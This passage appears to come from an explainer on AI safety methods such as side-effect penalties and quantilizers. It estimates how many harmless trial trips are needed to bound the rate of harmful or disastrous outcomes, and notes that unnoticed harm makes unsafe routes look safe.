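| Penalising side effects | The penalty registers the harm, and doing nothing is safe | Only if hitting people changes what the robot can reach or achieve |

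Trust in a base policy is the easiest of these to check, because designers can measure the harm it does. If each trip is either harmful or harmless, about 3,000 harmless trips in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in 1,000 is harmful. The one-sided bound on measured cost is harder to check because it needs an upper limit on harm in every state the agent might reach, including states nobody has seen.

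The check takes many more trips for disasters. Being confident that a disaster happens on fewer than one trip in a million takes about 3 million trips, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still make it ten times as likely. Somebody also has to be able to recognise the harm when it happens. If nobody opens the parcels after a trip over the ramp, 3,000 trips on route B would look as safe as 3,000 trips on route C.
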